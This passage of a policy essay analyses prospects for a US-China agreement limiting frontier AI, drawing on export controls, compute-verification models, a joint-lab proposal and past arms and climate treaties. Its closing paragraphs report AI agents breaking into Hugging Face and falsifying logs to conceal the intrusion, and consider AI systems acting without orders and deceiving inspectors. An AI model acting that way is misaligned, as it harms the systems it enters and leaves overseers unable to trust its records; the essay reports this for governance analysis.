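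Chinese experts gave more specific objections in December at a forum in Hong Kong. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

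These are advisers' views, and the Chinese government may take a different position in negotiations. Their reported views mainly concern the drawbacks of restrictions and their proponents' motives. Neither Gao nor Gong argued that China should refuse a limit because the United States would gain more from it, although Gong's remark about vested interests may hint at that suspicion.

Gao's narrower limit, like Amodei's, is aimed at systems that change themselves or their successors without enough human direction. Both governments should find it easier to accept because it would leave most AI development alone. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers may not know beforehand when a model will cross a limit. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reports that he preferred better monitoring to a slowdown.

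### Export controls

The United States already limits Chinese AI development by restricting sales of advanced chips. This is a policy of relative gains, because American firms lose sales so that China will lose more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States loses 5 from a restriction and China loses 20. In Grieco's formula, the restriction is worth −5 − k(−20 + 5), or −5 + 15k, to the United States, where k measures how much it cares about the gap between the two countries' payoffs. A government that cared only about its immediate gains would reject the restriction, but one with a k above one third would adopt it.

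A government with a k of zero, meaning it doesn't mind others gaining more, might also adopt export controls if it expected China to use the chips to threaten it later. On Powell's account, that would be a concern about the government's own future security. Export controls therefore show that Washington worries about China's progress, but not which theory best explains why.

US controls on chip exports to China have not been consistent. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, and critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. In November 2026, Washington tightened the controls again.

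American chip controls make it harder for Chinese officials to trust American proposals for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown, but also for tighter chip controls and action against Chinese developers that copy American models. Forbes quotes a Global Times commentary that described his plan as first suffocating Chinese development to widen the gap, then offering talks on slowing down. China Daily said Washington was turning to software restrictions because its chip restrictions had failed.

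State media have an obvious reason to attack export controls, so these articles are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. The controls also did not prevent the incident channel or the promise on military decisions. They are probably a bigger obstacle to a limit on development, which would freeze a gap that China thinks the United States created on purpose.

US export controls on chips could also give Washington something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. In a similar pact on AI, the United States might sell China chips for running existing models if China stopped training more capable ones. But China could use many of the same chips for training, which would make the pact easier to break.

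### Checking chips and data centres

Negotiators have a reason to base a limit on computing power, because frontier training uses many specialised chips in buildings that need a lot of electricity, and these are easier to find than a new algorithm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines one such proposal, Plan A from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI equalled the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and train models only in audited clusters, and inspectors would count the chips and check the data centres.

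Inspectors would need to know how a company was using its chips as well as how many it had, because it can use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research or train a stronger model. Inspecting how chips are used raises the transparency-security trade-off again.

Gan's model also suggests that a pause may become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Suppose the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain to be learned as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader would have less time to discover the breach and respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter one, and at some point that monitoring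 would cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Terms of the pause | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 18.9 months |
| Both do matched safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot hold at all |

None of these cases comes close to the five years that Plan A requires. The figures depend on illustrative assumptions, including computing power that doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. A pact that also limited buying new chips should last longer. But Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so the agreement might fail sooner if inspections also revealed secrets.

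The best security argument for export controls comes from the same model. In it, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip controls could therefore make a pause easier for the United States to enforce, but could also give China more reason to refuse one.

### A joint laboratory

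Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, reject a ban on powerful AI because it would give up large benefits in medicine, science and industry. They want the United States and China to build powerful AI together. Their laboratory would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one and receive both governments' AI investment. It would produce one base model, which each country would adapt to its own needs. Each country would get roughly half of the computing power for running models.

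One proposal gives more weight to relative gains than most do. Two countries would share the same AI model and divide the computing power, so that neither would have to fear that the other would win. A model is far easier to share than a stock of missiles because copying it costs almost nothing. Dividing the computing power matters because a country with many more chips could run many more copies of the model.

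But the leader would have to give up its lead on the first day. In the worked example, the United States would trade a 70 per cent chance of winning for equality, which it would do only if it thought the race dangerous enough. China would also gain know-how that its researchers could take home if the arrangement broke down.

The strongest objection is that the laboratory would be under pressure to keep racing. Goldstein and Salib recognise that if the two countries merely promised to share their models, one could keep a better model secret, so they propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. But the laboratory could then slow down for safety only if both governments were sure that nobody had a secret project close behind it. That would require inspections, so the proposal doesn't avoid the problem of verification.

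### The stag-hunt argument

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the contest over AI is misunderstood. One country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, as China's freely available models show. Both countries could gain from trade in AI and from avoiding mistakes that might cause a conflict. Babic and Wong therefore see the contest as a stag hunt and recommend stronger international institutions and a larger role for middle powers such as India, Saudi Arabia and France.

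Because AI software is easy to copy, many civilian uses can benefit several countries at once. Two countries can use the same model to find new medicines, for example, and neither is worse off. This argument is weaker for military power, because only one country can be ahead, even if both have the same model. Ease of copying makes little difference if leaders mainly want the lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a related objection, that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave each side's payoffs unchanged. If both governments would gain by breaking a pause, more trust would only make each a better target for the other. In the paper's worked example, both would gain whenever they believe the risk of losing control is below 6.7 per cent. Above that, a government does better to keep the pause if its partner does, and Babic and Wong's remedies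 could be enough.

Which description fits therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A voluntary pause might change their beliefs if it gave researchers time to find evidence of serious risk. The agent incidents of 2026 have already given both governments some evidence, although none came close to the permanent loss of control assumed in the models.

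## How well past treaties predict cooperation on AI

Models of an AI race depend on guesses about what leaders believe, whereas past treaties leave a record of what states did. That record can help predict cooperation on AI only if the treaties changed states' behaviour and AI resembles what they covered, and researchers disagree about both conditions.

### Whether treaties work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed the statistical evidence on treaties' effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects (Hoffman, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). They then combined the results of 82 of them.

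The studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how far off the estimate might be by chance. If a treaty seems to have cut pollution by 10 per cent and the standard error is 5 percentage points, Z is 2, which researchers usually accept as a sign of a real effect. A study with four times as much data might find the same cut with a standard error of 2.5 points, making Z 4. A high Z is therefore strong evidence of an effect, but the effect may still be small.

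Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, accept that some of these treaties may seem ineffective only because they haven't been studied rigorously. Others may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

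Treaties outside trade and finance worked better if they had a means of enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, as Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* One likely reason is that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by imposing a tariff.

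The review's link between enforcement and successful treaties looks discouraging for AI, because the understandings between the United States and China include no known penalties. But the review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it provides no evidence about the hotline, SALT I or the INF Treaty. It also can't establish that enforcement made the treaties work, since states may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply.

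The timing of the effects also leaves it unclear whether treaties caused them. Studies found larger effects when states signed a treaty than when it took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations may influence governments, but the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they were already changing their policies.

### Promises that cost little to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) centred *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* on this doubt. They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anybody enforces them. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of means or sudden economic change, and preferred discussion and technical help to punishment.

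Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends concerts in her district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and hears few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that states promised things that were easy to do.

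Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each is tempted to cheat on an agreement to lower them. They can sustain a 5 per cent cut by threatening to bring back high tariffs for two periods. A deeper cut needs a longer punishment, and even a permanent return to high tariffs is not enough to sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

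Many famous agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT I let both sides add submarine launchers and improve their missiles, and SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also doubted the depth of the Montreal Protocol, because most of the early cuts came before ratification, though this doubt applies less to its later limits. The INF Treaty required deep cuts with no formal penalties, but Downs and colleagues thought the transformation of the Soviet Union might explain why it succeeded.

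They found a better example of enforcement in rules for oil tankers. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but ships kept discharging many times the legal amount. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and almost every owner complied. The new rule was also easier to check, because inspectors could see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Negotiators who want to limit AI face a similar choice between counting chips and trying to measure what a model can do.

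In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins replied to a later version of the argument that states sign only what they already intend to do. Both sides used data on an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for things such as imports. Simmons had estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The political scientist Jana von Stein adjusted for the kind of country that signs and got 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins showed that this adjustment lowered the estimate by only about 4 points, and that other statistical choices explained most of the gap. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, their results were close to the original estimate.

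They also argued that a treaty can attract governments that mean to comply and still influence them later. A government that has staked its reputation on a promise has a reason to keep it when changing conditions make breaking it tempting.

The reply shows that, at least in finance, states do not comply only because they choose promises that are easy to keep. It is weaker evidence about arms, where a government may care more about its security than its reputation. Statistical studies have not settled the question for arms. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 studies of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affected the spread of nuclear weapons, and their findings conflict.

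The Lima promise on nuclear launches required no sacrifice, so if the United States and China keep it, we will learn very little about whether they would keep a limit on frontier AI.

### Comparisons with nuclear weapons and the climate

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas draws three lessons from nuclear history. Norms that states build into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. Organised communities of experts can help start arms control. Many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex, fast-moving systems eventually produce even when everybody follows the rules.

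The lesson about experts is well supported, because American and Soviet scientists helped arms control by measuring explosions at each other's test sites. The lesson about accidents is that states should not rely on human approval, since an officer who has to decide in a hurry is part of the fast-moving system. The lesson about norms is the least certain, because a norm may spread mainly among states that did not want to break it anyway.

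Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons.
- Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of states can withhold. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but smugglers have moved them into China and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
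- Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

Their argument is strongest against plans to stop AI from spreading to many countries. It is weaker against a limit between two countries that already have the technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated SALT I. Such a limit would have to cover only the largest training runs, which still need very many chips.

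If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's value rises gradually, governments also have less reason to fear a rival's gain, because a lead of several months would not let one country dominate another. But Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its inventor a lasting advantage, and leaders who talk of winning the race seem to expect one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China's reaction to American calls for an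 AI slowdown seems similar. Hatz gives good reasons to study nuclear history, but that history may still be a poor basis for forecasts.

Climate treaties have a different weakness as a guide to cooperation on AI. No government wants warming for its own sake, and most would happily replace coal with a clean energy source that was just as cheap. In AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one its developer was trying to build, so there may be no harmless substitute.

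### The cases compared

The table compares 15 precedents with seven AI cases. A military gain is one that a state could turn into force or coercion. An action is worth taking alone if a state benefits from it whatever the others do. Side payments include trading an advantage in one weapon for an advantage in another. A limit on capability restricts a state's weapons or AI.

| Case | Military gain | Checking exposes secrets | States needed | Worth taking alone | Side payments possible | Limits capability | Outcome |
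|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol and Kigali Amendment | No | No | Many | For some | Yes | No | Worked |
| Kyoto Protocol | Indirect | No | Many | No | Yes | No | Failed: US stayed out |
| Paris Agreement | Indirect | No | Many | Yes, at modest targets | Yes | No | Mixed: many members, weak pledges |
| SALT I missile freeze | Yes | No | 2 | No | Yes | Loosely | Worked, but limited little |
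| ABM Treaty | Yes | No | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Worked for 30 years |
| SALT II | Yes | No | 2 | No | Yes | Loosely | Failed: never ratified |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes, until narrowed | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Worked; ended 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Many | For the US | Hard | Yes | Failed: Soviet cheating |
| New START | Yes | Tolerable | 2, then China mattered | No | Yes | Yes | Worked for a decade; expired 2026 |
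| Describing nuclear locks to the Soviet Union | No | No | 2 | Yes | Not needed | No | Worked: US shared the idea |
| Sharing nuclear locks with China | Possible | Yes | 2 | Yes | Possible | No | Failed: US refused |
| 1963 hotline and 1971 accident agreement | No | No | 2 | Partly | Not needed | No | Worked |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | No | No | 2 | Partly | Not needed | No | Worked |
| Nuclear accident convention | No | Little | Many | Partly | Not needed | No | Worked, with gaps |
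| US-China crisis lines | Little | No | 2 | For the US | Possible | No | Failed in several crises |
| AI testing among allies | Some | Some | Few | Yes | Not needed | No | Under way |
| US-China testing standards | Little, for protocols | Little | 2 | Partly | Yes | No | Exchange planned |
| US-China AI incident channel | Little | Some | 2 | If the other side believes reports | Yes | No | Agreed; no known use |
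| US-China pledges on human control | Little | Not checked | 2 | Mostly | Not needed | Barely | Made; one has no joint text |
| Non-binding AI declarations | No | Not checked | Many | Yes | Not needed | No | Uneven support |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Several military powers | No | Hard | Yes | Not agreed |
| Limit on frontier AI | Yes | Yes | At least 2 | If the danger seems large | Hard | Yes | Not agreed |

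The precedents contradict the most obvious prediction, that states will refuse to limit their own power. Four of the six precedents that limited capability worked for a time, compared with five of the nine that did not limit it. Governments probably attempt such limits only when they see a fair chance of success, as Downs and colleagues would expect, so the higher success rate does not mean that weapons are easier to limit than accidents are to report.

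The risk of exposing secrets better distinguishes the cases that succeeded from those that failed. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the proposal to share nuclear weapon locks with China overcame this risk. The INF Treaty faced it too, but worked once negotiators had limited what inspectors could see. The other successful arms limits relied on satellites or on inspections that both sides could tolerate.

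Those successful limits also let two states trade one advantage for another. The United States had much less to trade over biological weapons because it had already given up its own. Both proposed AI limits resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than SALT I, because checking compliance is intrusive and neither side has an obvious way to compensate the other. Testing standards and the incident channel look more like the hotline.

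### Cases that fit badly

The US-China crisis lines have almost the same entries in the table as the 1963 hotline, yet China repeatedly left calls unanswered. The difference may be due to what each government thinks of the other's military activity, which the table doesn't record. The new AI incident channel resembles the hotline in its subject and the US-China crisis lines in its parties, so the precedents support opposite forecasts for it.

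SALT II had the same features as SALT I but failed, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Kyoto failed even though checking compliance would have exposed few secrets and emission trading offered a kind of side payment. Available estimates suggest that Kyoto would have cost the United States far more than the country would have gained. None of the six features concerns whether an agreement is worth having.

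*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the success of weapons limits to their feasibility and their desirability, which depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. On this account, frontier AI is hard to limit partly because governments agree more about its value than about its danger. The account is weak because desirability is easy to infer from the outcome, much like Grieco's k, the weight a state gives to a rival's larger gain.

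Even perfect ratings could not establish which features matter, because six features with only two possible values each would give 64 combinations, and 15 precedents can cover at most 15 of them. Seven of the ten precedents that needed two states worked, compared with two of the five that needed many. Poirier and Hoffman also found that smaller negotiating groups tend to do better. But the pattern in these precedents could be luck. If the nine successes had fallen among the 15 cases at random, the two-state cases would have had seven or more of them about 29 per cent of the time.

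The cases are not independent either. Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty on the same day, and the United States was central to every case in the table. The ratings are also judgements by people who already know how the cases ended. The table is therefore better for finding an agreement's likely weak point than for estimating its chance of success.

### What AI adds

Some features of AI have no close precedent. Private companies build frontier models, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union owned the missiles they agreed to limit. The chemical industry is a partial precedent, because private firms such as DuPont made the CFCs that governments restricted. But those firms could sell substitutes, and governments could measure how much they produced. An AI developer may know much more about its models than its government does, so the government may fail to keep a promise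 because it doesn't know what the developer is doing. Even the developer can be slow to notice a problem, as OpenAI was after the attack on Hugging Face.

AI also changes faster than governments negotiate. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, but the weapons changed slowly enough that a five-year freeze still made sense. The Montreal Protocol is a better model because its tightened limits take effect after six months. Even so, six months is about as long as the American lead in AI, so a limit could be out of date by the time it took effect.

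A treaty to eliminate AI models would be harder to verify than one to eliminate missiles, because models can be copied. Inspectors could watch workers cut up an SS-20 missile, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, no later agreement can recover them. Hatz describes research by Mauricio Baker, who thinks checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if they focused on chips. Such checks would help enforce a limit on training new models, but would help much less with dangerous models that already exist. Copying also helps negotiators, because a country can share a model as a side payment and still keep its own.

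An AI system may act without orders, and this is the hardest feature to compare with past treaties. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, like that of Downs and colleagues, assumes that a government breaks a limit because it expects to gain, so the threat of losing the agreement can deter it. That threat would not deter an AI system that its own government does not control. The managerial school, which sees breaches as failures of management, would suit such a case better, and the right response might be technical help instead of retaliation.

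Nuclear accidents are the closest precedent, but an AI system, unlike a reactor, can conceal what it did. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified the logs that investigators would use to tell an accident from an attack. Inspectors under an AI treaty might therefore have to consider deception by the system as well as by the state. A government misled by an AI system could report false information in good faith.
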